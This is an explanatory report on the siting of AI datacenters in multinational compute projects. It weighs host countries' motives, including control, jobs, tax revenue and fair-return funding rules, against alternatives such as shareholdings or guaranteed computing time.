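# Why governments want AI datacenters on their own soil: local investment, secure national instances and the siting of multinational compute projects

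## Multinational compute projects and what it means to host one

In a multinational compute project, several governments jointly fund or oversee the building of computing capacity for artificial intelligence, whoever operates it. The idea borrows from older joint ventures such as CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, the organisation through which governments set up a shared network of communications satellites. Most of the AI projects are still only proposals. The governments involved in any of them would have to decide early where to put the datacenters, and the countries that get some of them are called host countries. Governments want to be hosts for reasons ranging from construction jobs to war planning.

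### What is inside the building

An AI datacenter is a large hall, or a campus of halls, full of racks of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, and cables connect thousands of them so they can work on a single problem. The site also needs a high-capacity grid connection, transformers, backup generators, and pumps and chillers to carry off the heat. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 such machines, it used 200,000 AI chips, had a hardware cost of $7 billion and required 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. The survey also found that hardware cost and power needs were doubling every year, so these figures are already out of date.

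The chips are used for training and inference. To train a model, they process a huge amount of text and other data, measure how far the model's predictions miss, and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions more accurate. Each chip handles part of the job and must repeatedly exchange results with the others, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers have therefore concentrated training in as few buildings as the available power allowed. The finished weights are saved as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model to answer requests, which is called inference. Each user's request is independent of the others, so a company or government can copy the weights to fifty sites and have each site serve the people nearby.

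A Korean example illustrates how much more hardware it takes to train a model than to store it. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. At one byte per parameter, the finished file is about 519 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Four H200s have enough memory to hold it, though a service with many users would need considerably more.

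### Why countries would share the bill

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its case for pooling resources on the difference between training and inference costs. Training a model costs the same whether it ends up with one million users or a hundred million, while inference costs grow with the number of users in each country.

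In the memo's projection for 2027, the leading training run costs $2.8 billion and the leading chip cluster costs $10.8 billion. If ten countries of equal size each wanted a leading model that year, they would have to pay for ten runs and ten clusters unless they worked together. Splitting one run and one cluster equally would reduce each country's share to $280 million for the run and $1.08 billion for the cluster. Each would still pay its own inference bill in full, because sharing the model does not reduce the number of people who use it.

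These projections are rough. Abecassis and colleagues start from a 2025 baseline and extend past growth rates of 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. They note that the chief executive of Anthropic expected training runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026, while their projection for that year is $1.1 billion. A developer also pays for experiments and failed attempts on top of the successful run. If the true fixed cost is several times higher, countries have more reason to share it, but it is also more doubtful that a group of middle-sized countries could afford it at all.

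The argument is about funding, which is a separate question from siting. Ten governments can pay into one fund and still spread the chips across ten countries if they accept slower or more complicated training. Abecassis and colleagues think spreading the chips out is feasible to some extent, citing methods that link datacenters across borders for a single training job and a Franco-British collaboration working on those methods. But they expect concentrated compute to keep a marginal performance advantage, and they want many researchers working in the same place, so they recommend a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Some members would therefore pay for training without hosting any of it.

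### The main proposals

The Oxford memo addresses "AI bridge powers", meaning countries that have research talent, data and some computing of their own but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They would build frontier models jointly to avoid depending on American or Chinese ones.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for a European institution for research on trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institution would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over the first three years. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

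*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches an "Intelsat for AGI", a coalition to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes.

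All three are still only proposals in late 2026. CERN for AI is closest to an official agenda, because Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a CERN-like institution for AI before the think tank published its blueprint, though the price and design are the think tank's own. In the Oxford memo, researchers appeal to governments and leave much of the partnership's structure to whichever states might found it. Forethought's author calls the note work in progress and does not plan to pursue the research further.

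The projects governments have actually begun together are more modest. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, is helping to fund 1HealthAI, a planned centre for health-related AI in Santiago de Compostela. CNAS puts the centre's budget at $97.1 million, with the Spanish and Galician governments as the other sponsors. The EU also plans to build AI gigafactories, which would be much larger joint projects.

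### Where the compute is now

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The newest figures on location come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks AI chips through customs and production records. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. The American share is rising. Epoch estimates that 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, as reported in 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

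Older figures are still cited. Abecassis and colleagues gave shares of 75 percent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the EU, and CNAS still puts the United States and China together at 90 percent. Both rely on a catalogue of GPU clusters in which Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the performance in the United States as of May 2025. That catalogue was far from complete. In October 2025 it held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (compute expressed as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 together, while Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, put the world total at 17.1 million. Customs data are more comprehensive but capture smuggled chips poorly. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third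 of the country's total, so the 10 percent may be somewhat low.

The largest sites are distributed even more unevenly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), using Epoch AI's data, reported that more than 60 giant AI datacenters were operating or under construction in July 2026, and that China had three of the top 60. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Huawei's datacenter in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But these giant datacenters account for only about 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Most AI chips are in smaller datacenters or ones that nobody has catalogued, and a country can host some of the world's inference without a site as large as Colossus 2.

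Counting AI compute by owner gives a different picture from counting it by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. This figure is close to the 72 percent located in the United States only by coincidence. Chips in an Amazon datacenter in Frankfurt, for example, count towards the companies' share but not the US share. Ownership also differs from use, because most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI.

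### Four meanings of "our own datacenter"

A minister who asks for "our own datacenter" may mean any of four things. Location is where the building stands. Ownership is legal title to the building and the chips. Operation is the daily running of the datacenter, including holding the administrator passwords, installing updates and letting in repair crews. Legal jurisdiction is the power of courts and governments to give the owner or operator binding orders.

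Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where companies are headquartered from where activity takes place across the whole AI supply chain, from materials to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in that chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov write that neither connection establishes government control on its own.

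A European country that hosts an American cloud company's datacenter has some real powers over it. Its police can enter, its regulators can set conditions, its grid operator can cut the power, and in an emergency its parliament could seize the building. But the seized datacenter might well not provide a working service, because the engineers, software updates and encryption keys may all be elsewhere. The host also shares jurisdiction with the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. The customers may be foreign as well. American export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, as Epoch AI explains in its work on chip smuggling. Hosting also brings a new danger. Brookings' *The national security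 implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that datacenters may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, and an attack on this one would take place on the host's territory.

A government that owns a datacenter may not fully control it. The government of Abu Dhabi owns the emirate's Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on domestic soil, but CNAS lists the American company Oracle as its provider and operator. Jurisdiction is therefore split, because Washington can give orders to Oracle. More than three-fifths of the 185 projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. CNAS argues that a government that builds a national datacenter to escape American cloud platforms only moves its exposure to another layer of American technology.

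State-owned sites abroad are rarer. Estonia keeps copies of essential state databases on its own servers in a Luxembourg datacenter, under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy. Those servers are a backup and have nothing to do with AI, but a government could house a training cluster on similar terms in a country with cheap electricity. It would own and operate the cluster and, by agreement, have most of the jurisdiction over it. But the land, power line and access road would still belong to someone else, and the site's inviolability would depend on whether the host's future governments honored the agreement.

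Abecassis and colleagues set conditions on two of the four, location and ownership. The partnership they propose should minimise its use of compute that is in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. They accept that it might start by renting compute, but warn that data and algorithms could be poorly protected, a provider could tamper with a model's behaviour, and access could end if relations worsened. A datacenter on the Abu Dhabi pattern inside a member state would meet both conditions and still leave the partnership exposed to many of these risks, because a foreign operator can tamper with models or withdraw no matter who owns the chips. The partnership therefore also needs a condition on who operates the datacenter.

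### Would anyone have built there unasked?

A project may choose a site for technical reasons, such as a grid that can deliver the power or links fast enough for the chips to train together. It may also have commercial reasons, such as cheap electricity, quick permits or nearby customers. Political reasons are harder to spot, since nearly every site that a government wants comes with a technical or commercial justification. The test is whether the project would have chosen the same site had no government asked for it. If so, the government's demand changed nothing. Otherwise, the demand's effect on the project is the extra expense and delay compared with the site it would have picked.

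A developer free to choose any site would build a datacenter beside a hydroelectric dam if the river made power cheap there. But if power is cheap because the state waived a tax to attract datacenters, the government has used a financial incentive to influence the choice. A fair test of whether the developer would have chosen the site anyway is to compare the sites again using the power price without the waiver.

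Data-residency laws require certain data, such as health records, to stay inside the country. A company that sells AI to hospitals there must then run inference on domestic machines, some or all of which it would not have built without the law. The site is political in origin even though the company built it to keep a customer. The law governs only where the machines that handle those records are located, not who owns and runs them or where the model was trained. Some of the capacity might have been built anyway for customers who prefer nearby servers, so it makes more sense to measure the law's effect in megawatts than in whole buildings. If 60 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site would have been built regardless, the law accounts for the other 40.

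A treaty may promise a site for technical rather than political reasons, since negotiators may simply write down the location that engineers had already ranked first. Forethought's plan would put half of the project's datacenters in the United States, partly to win American support and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries. But 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States without such a treaty, so the political part of the plan is more plausibly the commitment to build the other half elsewhere.

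Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the government's request, and the people who know most may have reasons to misrepresent it. A minister may want credit for a datacenter that was coming anyway, and a company seeking a subsidy may say it was about to build abroad. Evidence from before the request is more reliable than either account. Such evidence includes an internal ranking of sites, rival bids, the time to power at each candidate site (the months from approval to first operation), or a plan for another country that the company dropped after the government called.

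## Why finance ministries ask for datacenters at home

A finance ministry that pays into a multinational compute project has to defend the payment in its own parliament, and the simplest defence is that some of the money comes back. The argument for requiring local investment, meaning that part of the spending must take place on national territory, has three premises. The first is that public money sent abroad needs a return that voters and auditors can see. The second is that a datacenter provides one through construction spending, jobs, tax and new business for other firms. The third is that this return is larger than the ministry would get by spending the same money on a shareholding in the project or on guaranteed computing time at a foreign site. The third premise matters because a datacenter can benefit its host and still be a poor use of the ministry's money.

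No finance minister seems to have made this case in public for a jointly funded project, so the motive is inferred from ministers' frequent comments about private datacenters. In her February 2026 budget speech, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, cited a wish to "boost investment in data centers" as a reason for a long tax holiday, according to w.media's *India offers tax holiday till 2047 to foreign cloud service providers* (2026). The Australian treasurer, Jim Chalmers, cited datacenter spending as evidence of "a boom in private investment", according to the Great Southern Herald's *Jim Chalmers spruiks data centre boom*. Capital Brief reported that his junior minister, Daniel Mulino, was calling AI and datacenters a national priority at an industry event just as Australia's largest datacenter company put $3 billion into Saudi Arabia instead.

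In Britain the technology secretary makes the official case, which puts less emphasis on growth. Piper (2026), in *Gathering clouds over data centres*, quotes the government's main reasons for onshore capacity: protecting sensitive data, getting the benefits of adoption, and building resilience to global shocks.

These ministers were trying to attract companies that would spend their own money. In a joint project, governments spend public money, so they probably face at least as much pressure to show a benefit at home. The fair-return rules of older joint programmes, which tie a member's contracts to its contributions, are better evidence of that pressure than ministers' speeches.

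### What voters and auditors can see

A datacenter is a visible result that a government can point to. In PoliticsHome's *AI minister wants deindustrialised areas benefit tech sector growth*, an interviewer asked Feryal Clark, then Britain's AI minister, what results residents of the new "AI growth zones" would see by the end of the Parliament. She said they would "see the data centre, see new high-skilled jobs".

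Auditors can't judge a datacenter's local benefits from the building alone. Virginia, which has the world's largest datacenter market, probably has the best public records of these benefits, because state law makes operators that claim its sales-tax exemption report their jobs, investment and tax savings every year. Even so, the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) warns that operators supplied the figures and no agency independently validated them. Fourteen other US states publish nothing about what their datacenter tax breaks cost, according to a study by the campaign group Good Jobs First, described in News From The States' *Many states don't report losses data center tax breaks, study says*. By January 2026 the British government had reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment and more than 15,000 expected jobs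 in five growth zones, but Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that these are mainly commitments and forecasts.

A government that holds shares in a multinational compute project receives annual accounts, and the project can meter computing time to the hour. A ministry worried about accountability to auditors could write reporting duties and inspection rights into the founding agreement, wherever the chips are. A domestic site's advantage is with voters, because they are unlikely to read the accounts.

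### Where a billion dollars goes

Most of the cost of an AI datacenter is the computing equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of capital spending, and an Epoch AI breakdown that puts the share at around 70 percent. On a $1 billion site, that leaves $200–300 million for land, buildings, electrical systems, cooling and engineering. Some of this money also goes abroad, since many hosts import their generators and chillers.

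Virginia's figures are close to the lower estimate. JLARC, the state legislature's audit office, found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that IT and mechanical equipment took 68 percent of datacenter investment and construction about 20 percent. Most of the construction money probably stayed in Virginia, with firms that clear sites, put up steel frames and install wiring, while most of the equipment money went to suppliers elsewhere. The tax department's later returns show a similar split, although total investment more than doubled. Operators invested $80.6 billion in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, of which $54.8 billion (68 percent) went on tax-exempt equipment and software and $19.6 billion on buildings and site works.

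Australia is the better guide for a country that makes no servers. *The state of Australian business investment in 2026*, from the economic policy research body CEDA, estimates that imported equipment accounts for more than 80 percent of the cost of a typical new datacenter. Servers and GPUs make up 68 percent of the build cost, and all of them are imported. Networking equipment adds 7 percent, electrical systems 5 and cooling for the IT equipment 4. On those shares, Australian firms and landowners would receive less than $200 million of the $1 billion. East & Partners' *IT investment surge drives capex to 2012 mining boom highs* reports a lower estimate, that up to half of the country's A$155 billion pipeline will go on imports.

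Imports matter because gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces. Statisticians add the price of an imported server to investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying one does not directly raise GDP. This is why Australia's datacenter boom shows up much more in investment figures than in growth figures. CommBank's *Australia’s data centre boom* (2026) forecasts that datacenter investment will add about 0.2 percentage points to real GDP growth in each of 2026 and 2027, even though the bank calls it the dominant driver of business investment.

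The local share also shrinks as the site ages. Operators typically replace a datacenter's computers about every five years but keep the building. Suppose a $1 billion site has $750 million of IT equipment, and its owner replaces all of it twice, at the same price, over 15 years. Total spending comes to $2.5 billion, and the original $250 million for everything else falls from a quarter of the total to a tenth. Upkeep of the building would raise that share a little.

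A host can gain more from a datacenter if suppliers move in too. JLARC found that makers of cooling, electrical and fibre equipment had recently set up or expanded in Virginia because of its large datacenter market. But Northern Virginia had 13 percent of the world's reported datacenter capacity at the time. Manufacturers are unlikely to build a transformer factory near a single site that a country wins in negotiations over a joint project.

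### Jobs during construction and afterwards

According to the operators JLARC interviewed, a typical datacenter of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. About 1,500 people work on the site at the height of construction, but a building takes only 12 to 18 months to finish. Datacenter employees and contractors in Virginia earn about $100,000 a year on average, and many of the construction trades pay well without requiring a degree.

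JLARC's best-known figure is much larger, at 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of GDP a year, a little over 1 percent of the state's totals. It comes from an input-output model, which traces datacenter spending to suppliers and then to the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. Construction accounts for 59,000 of the jobs, and JLARC acknowledges that these last only as long as companies keep building at the same rate. Such models also count workers who would otherwise have been employed elsewhere, such as an electrician who would have been wiring a hospital, so the true gain is smaller in a country short of electricians.

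Datacenter operators in Virginia reported 2,807 new jobs in their returns for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, or one new permanent job for every $28.7 million invested. *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* (Hill, 2026), a draft paper for the American Institute for Economic Research, reports about 1,500 construction workers and 357 permanent jobs for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

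Counting jobs at a datacenter leaves out those at firms it attracts or helps to grow, and two studies from May 2026 try to measure this wider effect. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) used records of about 770 US facilities. They compared each county that got a datacenter with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mixture of other counties that had followed the same path beforehand. After the datacenter arrived, total private employment rose 4–5 percent above the twin's, and information-sector employment rose 22 percent. The information-sector gain occurred mainly in counties with hyperscale sites, the very large ones that cloud and AI companies run. In a follow-up note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), they traced most of that gain to a category called "other information services", with a smaller contribution from telecommunications,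 so the gain extends beyond the operators' own staff.

Companies choose promising counties for their datacenters, and those counties might have grown anyway. To account for this, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted each county's datacenter growth from features it had before the boom, such as nearby long-distance fibre, combined with the industry's growth abroad. They used only this predicted growth to estimate the effects. They too found lasting gains in jobs and in the number of businesses. Construction gains were stronger in the early years. House prices and water use rose and stayed higher, and electricity prices rose later.

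These results are more favourable to datacenters than the figure of 50 workers per building, and a ministry can fairly cite them. But they are new and still being revised. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* carries a notice that Bahar and Wright's findings on employment, wages and house prices changed when they enlarged the sample. Both studies measure counties, and a county can gain workers and firms that its neighbour loses. A national finance ministry gains nothing from such a shift, and neither study establishes how much of the county effect remains at national level.

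There is some reason to doubt that datacenters will draw AI talent to the places that host them. O'Malley, in *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?*, observes that British technology firms prefer London or Manchester, where the engineers are, because a few hundredths of a second of extra delay to a distant server make no difference to them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosting the most compute-intensive work may help attract researchers, whose discoveries would then justify more investment, but they do not measure this effect.

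### Who collects the tax

Datacenters can bring a small local government a lot of tax revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they provided 31 percent of local tax revenue in fiscal year 2023, while adding few children to the schools and little traffic to the roads. The county used part of the money to lower its property tax rate.

Much of this revenue comes from an annual tax on the computers themselves, and the amount depends heavily on the rate. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would yield $10.8 million over five years in one Virginia county and $0.4 million in another that had cut its rate to attract the industry. Alberta has neither a sales tax nor a property tax on datacenter equipment, which left it only the land, the building and the operator's profits to tax. It therefore designed a 2 percent levy on computer hardware at grid-connected sites of 75 megawatts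 or more, which comes to $15 million on $750 million of hardware. The levy is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. BLG (2025), a Canadian law firm, explains that the levy brings in money before the datacenter makes a profit, and that operators can later credit it against their provincial corporate tax. For a site that becomes profitable, the levy therefore mostly changes when the province gets its money.

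Virginia's state treasury gains less from datacenters than Loudoun does. The state has waived sales tax on datacenter equipment since 2010, and JLARC estimated that each dollar waived brought back 48 cents in revenue, compared with 41 cents for the average Virginia incentive. The tax department's estimate is more favourable because it includes local revenue. Over five years, the department expects investment from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 to generate $5.3 billion in tax, against $3.2 billion in waived sales tax. But about two-thirds of the $5.3 billion goes to local governments, while most of the waived tax would have gone to the state.

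Whether the exemption pays for itself depends on how much of the investment it caused. The department assumes 90 percent, a figure from JLARC. Hill cites economist Timothy Bartik's review of 34 estimates for business incentives in general, which has a central value near 12 percent. The department's totals allow a rough break-even calculation. With the exemption, Virginia and its localities collect $5.3 billion. If they had charged the tax and kept all the investment, they would have collected $8.6 billion, including the $3.2 billion they waived. The exemption therefore pays for itself if more than about 38 percent of the investment would otherwise have gone elsewhere. For the state treasury alone, the threshold is nearer 60 percent.

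The exemption is a bargain if 90 percent of the datacenter investment depended on it, but if only 12 percent did, it loses Virginia and its localities more than $2 billion. The true share for datacenters may well be above Bartik's average, since a company can run many computing jobs from any of several states, and nearly all of the large American markets are in states with similar exemptions. But operators' statements about whether they needed the exemption are weak evidence, as they are for any subsidised site.

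Governments have also underestimated the cost of these exemptions. Virginia's cost the state $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times the original annual projection, and Texas's passed $1 billion after the state expected $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data centers won billions in tax breaks. Some states are balking*. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal year 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to a Good Jobs First study reported in AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*. An exemption without a cap costs more as the industry grows and chips get more expensive, so a treasury that grants one commits to an unknown cost.

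The American evidence does not cover multinational projects, which may be exempt from some taxes. If the member states set the project up as an intergovernmental organisation, like CERN, the host would normally exempt it from direct taxes. The host would still tax construction workers' wages and local contractors' profits, but it would give up the kind of revenue that made Loudoun rich. A ministry that expects tax from a site therefore needs to know who will own it, and in what legal form, before estimating the revenue.

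### The fear of a shrinking tax base

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a newer fiscal argument for hosting datacenters. They argue that if automation shifts much of a country's income from wages to companies, a country that hosts none of the relevant corporate activity may lose tax base and get no new revenue to replace it. They recommend that countries bring as much frontier AI activity as possible within their tax jurisdiction, through datacenters, local subsidiaries or negotiated revenue-sharing.

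As Ieong, Saputra and colleagues explain in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, tax labour income considerably more heavily than capital income. An economy can therefore grow while its tax revenue falls, if the growth replaces wages with profits. If those profits go to a foreign company, the domestic treasury may get no share of them.

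In a hypothetical case, an insurer replaces 100 claims handlers, each earning $50,000 a year, with AI agents rented from a foreign company for $2 million a year. If the government was taking 35 percent of the wages in income tax and social contributions, it loses $1.75 million a year. The insurer's profit rises by $3 million, and a 25 percent corporate tax on that brings in $750,000. The treasury is therefore $1 million a year worse off, before paying any unemployment benefit, even though the insurer handles the same claims for less money. The loss shrinks if the former claims handlers find other work.

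A domestic datacenter would recover little of the lost tax. Suppose half of the $2 million fee pays for computing at a domestic site. The tax due there depends on how much profit the site's owner declares locally, and multinational groups often treat a local datacenter as a contractor that recovers its costs plus a fixed margin. India's 2026 budget proposes to accept a margin of 15 percent on cost for datacenters that belong to the same group as the foreign cloud company they serve, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026). At that margin, $1 million of computing produces about $130,000 of taxable profit and, at a 25 percent tax rate, about $33,000 of tax, which is 3 percent of the treasury's loss. Even if the AI company moved its whole business into the country and kept half of the fee as profit, corporate tax would bring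 in only $250,000. Most of the loss arises because the country taxes wages more heavily than profits, which relocation would not change.

A host country makes more money if its datacenters also serve foreign customers, because it then earns its small margin on their automation as well as its own. A country with far more compute than it needs could collect a substantial sum.

India, however, is giving up much of what such a host might tax. Under the budget proposal, eligible foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian datacenters will pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047. India will still tax the datacenter company and the local reseller through which the foreign company must serve Indian customers. Entrepreneur India's *Budget 2026* reports that before the budget Nasscom, the software industry's association, had asked for assurance that using an Indian datacenter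 would not give a foreign company a "permanent establishment". Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign firm's business profits only if the firm has such an establishment, meaning a fixed place of business, there. The industry evidently thought that a datacenter might count as one, in which case India could have taxed some of the foreign company's profits. The finance ministry chose to give up that possible revenue to attract the investment.

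Competition of this kind weakens the whole argument. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* attributes part of the risk to weak international tax coordination and proposes a progressive global tax on corporate profits. Without an agreement of this sort, each potential host has a reason to undercut the others. A company that has already built a datacenter is easier to tax because it cannot move the building, but it decides again whether to reinvest there each time the chips wear out. Virginia's operators all told JLARC that ending the exemption would make it harder for the state to keep existing datacenters.

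Governments can also protect revenue without hosting datacenters. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect AI to erode both of the main tax bases of modern states, labour income and human consumption, but not at the same time. While people still do most of the consuming, a government can shift its taxes from work to spending, and it can tax what residents buy even if every chip is abroad. Taxing human consumption becomes inadequate only in a later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources themselves. A state with datacenters on its territory would then have something physical to tax, which a pure importer of AI services would not. The fiscal case for hosting is strongest in this scenario, which is also the most speculative. Korinek and Lockwood also evaluate sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing,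 and windfall clauses, under which a company agrees in advance to share exceptionally large profits. A wealth fund or a windfall clause gives a treasury a claim on AI profits even if the country hosts no datacenters.

### Shares, computing time or a building

A member of a joint project may hold shares, reserve computing time and host a site at the same time. The finance ministry has to compare these benefits when negotiators ask what it would give up for a site at home. It might have to accept a smaller shareholding, pay a larger contribution or agree to slower construction.

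If $200 million of the spending on the $1 billion site reaches domestic firms and workers, most of that money compensates them for their work, and only part of it is a gain. If the treasury collects 40 percent of the $200 million in taxes of all kinds, it receives $80 million once, and the added revenue is smaller if the same workers would have been employed elsewhere. A $1 billion shareholding that returned 8 percent a year would bring in $80 million every year. The datacenter would also generate revenue from its permanent staff and perhaps from property tax, while the shares might pay nothing. Many joint research bodies never distribute a profit, and a government that joined a project modeled on CERN would be foolish to budget for dividends.

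Shares also suit a ministry that fears automation, because they pay most if AI becomes very profitable, which is when wage taxes are most likely to fall short. The tax on a cost-plus datacenter depends on the site's running costs, so it would barely change if the model developer's profits grew tenfold. A ministry that cites the shrinking tax base as its reason for wanting a datacenter would therefore be better hedged by shares, if the project will sell them.

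The ministry can look up the value of guaranteed computing time. The Carnegie study assumes $10 an hour for Nvidia's GB200, so $100 million would buy ten million hours, enough to run about 1,140 GB200s all year for the country's universities, hospitals and start-ups. The contract would need to allow for better chips, because an hour on a 2026 machine will be worth much less in 2030. Hosting a datacenter does not by itself entitle a country to computing time, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a model running locally falls behind without updates from the provider.

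A host government can require an operator on its soil to work with local partners and share know-how, and it generally has an easier time negotiating with a company that has sunk money into its territory. The risk that a foreign supplier cuts off guaranteed computing hours in a crisis may justify a domestic site even when the finance ministry's calculations do not. In that case, the defence ministry should make the argument, and the project should design the site to protect against that risk.

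On the evidence so far, a finance ministry has a fair case for wanting some domestic return, but a weak case that a datacenter is a better financial deal than shares or computing time. The financial case for a datacenter is stronger in regions with idle construction workers, in countries that make some of the equipment, and where the government can tax the hardware. It is weaker if the ministry has to subsidise the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to offer faster permits and grid connections in return for commitments on tax or clean energy, rather than spend scarce public money on such a lucrative industry.

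### Ribbon-cutting and power bills

Ministers may want a datacenter even if they accept all of this. A government can announce it when it signs the deal, when work starts and when the site opens, and can put it in a region that has lost its old industries. Britain has built its policy around these advantages. The government promises local communities an initial £5 million per growth zone site, and the whole package could bring £100 billion of private investment and more than ten thousand jobs, according to a ministerial statement recorded by the UK Parliament. From April 2027, English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial premises, within their zones for 25 years, according to Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*. Operators get more, with an electricity saving that CMS, a law firm, puts at up to £80 million a year for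 a 500-megawatt datacenter.

Other electricity customers may end up paying for the industry's growth. JLARC found that Virginia's datacenters were covering their full share of current power costs. But it forecast that the state's electricity demand would double within ten years if unconstrained, mainly because of datacenters, and that even half of that growth would be difficult to supply. A typical household served by Dominion Energy, the main utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation. This forecast fits Alvarez and colleagues' finding that construction work increases before electricity prices do, an order that suits a politician focused on a single term.

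Most datacenters in Virginia use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more, so water is a smaller problem than people often think, at least there. Some neighbours have long complained about noise. A third of the state's datacenters are near homes, and their low hum rarely breaks local noise ordinances, which were written for noises like parties and barking dogs.

Opposition has begun to affect budgets. Most US states that offer datacenter tax incentives considered cutting them back in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Special Report*. CBPP, a Washington budget research centre, reports that Alabama tightened the time limits on its incentives and Oregon paused its subsidies pending study.

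Governments may struggle to steer datacenters to poorer regions. JLARC found that many of Virginia's economically distressed localities cannot compete for datacenters because they lack high-voltage lines or large stretches of flat land. In 2020 the state lowered the thresholds for its tax exemption in those areas to 10 jobs and $75 million of investment, but very few datacenters have qualified under them. Training might suit remote places better than ordinary cloud computing does, since it does not need customers nearby, but governments may still have to provide power lines first.

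## Funding rules that tie each member's money to its own territory

Governments demanded a domestic return on joint spending long before AI, and several joint programmes wrote this into their rules. The European Space Agency (ESA) tries to give each member's industry a share of contracts close to that member's share of the budget. The EU has set a stricter territorial rule for its AI gigafactories, very large datacenters that it plans to support jointly with national governments. A government pledges money for a gigafactory on its own soil and owes nothing if the winning bidders all build elsewhere.

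### How to calculate a fair return

A fair-return rule gives each member contracts or facilities roughly in proportion to what it paid. Programmes measure this with a return coefficient, the member's share of the contracts divided by its share of the contributions. A coefficient below 1 means the member's firms have won less than a proportionate share of the contracts.

Suppose countries A, B and C pay €500 million, €300 million and €200 million into a project. The project awards €800 million of contracts to firms in the three countries and spends the rest on staff and running costs. A's firms win €480 million, B's €200 million and C's €120 million. A paid 50 percent of the budget and its firms won 60 percent of the contracts by value, so its coefficient is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. B's is 25 divided by 30, or 0.83, and C's is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. If the rules guaranteed every country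 a coefficient of at least 0.9, the project would have to move €40 million of work from A's firms, €16 million to B's and €24 million to C's, even though A's firms may have been the cheapest bidders.

The formula compares shares, so a member can have a coefficient of 1 without getting its money back. Suppose the same three countries spend their €1 billion on a datacenter, and €750 million of it goes to American chip and server companies, leaving €250 million for firms in the three countries. If the project splits that €250 million in proportion to the contributions, all three members have a coefficient of 1, although C has paid €200 million and its firms have received €50 million.

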